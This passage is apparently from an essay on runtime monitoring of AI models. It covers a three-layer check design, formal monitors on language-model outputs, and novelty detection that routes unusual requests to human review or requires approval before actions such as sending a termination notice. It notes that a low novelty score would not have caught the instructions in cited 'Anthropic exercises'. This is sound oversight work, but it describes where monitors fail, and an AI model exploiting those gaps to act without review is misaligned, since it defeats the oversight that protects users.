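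The three-layer design fits robots best. A refund agent has no movements to control, so its third layer would mostly check individual transactions. The ODD layer is still valuable because most of its limits are facts that a program can look up, though a wrong reading would make it fail.

Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, supports a similar division of work, in which formal monitors would check the outputs of a language model whose reasoning nobody can verify. Language models could help translate written requirements into rules or predict what might happen next, but formal tools would still build and enforce the checks.

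### Using a detector without a validated domain

The strongest objection to novelty detection for general-purpose models is that the detector has no boundary to enforce. EASA assumes in its objectives that an applicant has declared a domain and collected evidence for it. The developer of a general-purpose model has many test results, including failures, but has not shown that the model performs as required throughout any region containing the tested inputs. A threshold on a novelty score would create a boundary without supplying the missing evidence. Worse, customers might take the absence of a flag as a sign that an answer is safe.

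This is a good reason not to let such a detector decide alone which requests the model answers, but a weaker reason not to use one to choose which requests people review. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, its staff can review 2,000, and 100 of the requests are of a new and untested kind. A random sample would include one of these about once every 50 days. If a detector flags 1% of all requests but 60% of the new kind, a sample drawn only from the flagged requests would include about 1.2 of them a day. The staff would find the gap in testing within days, even though the detector misses 40% of the new kind and nearly all its flags concern other requests.

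The developer can then write tests for the new use. If the new requests involve Estonian leases, the developer could have Estonian lawyers assess several hundred answers, then either declare that use validated or warn users about it. Part of the daily sample should remain random, because a detector with a poor reference set might never flag some kinds of request.

A flag can also restrict the model's actions without blocking its answer. The tenant could still receive comments on the lease, but the model would need approval before sending a termination notice to the landlord. It would be unsafe to give a model extra permissions because of a low novelty score, since the instructions in Anthropic's exercises would have looked familiar while the connection was open.
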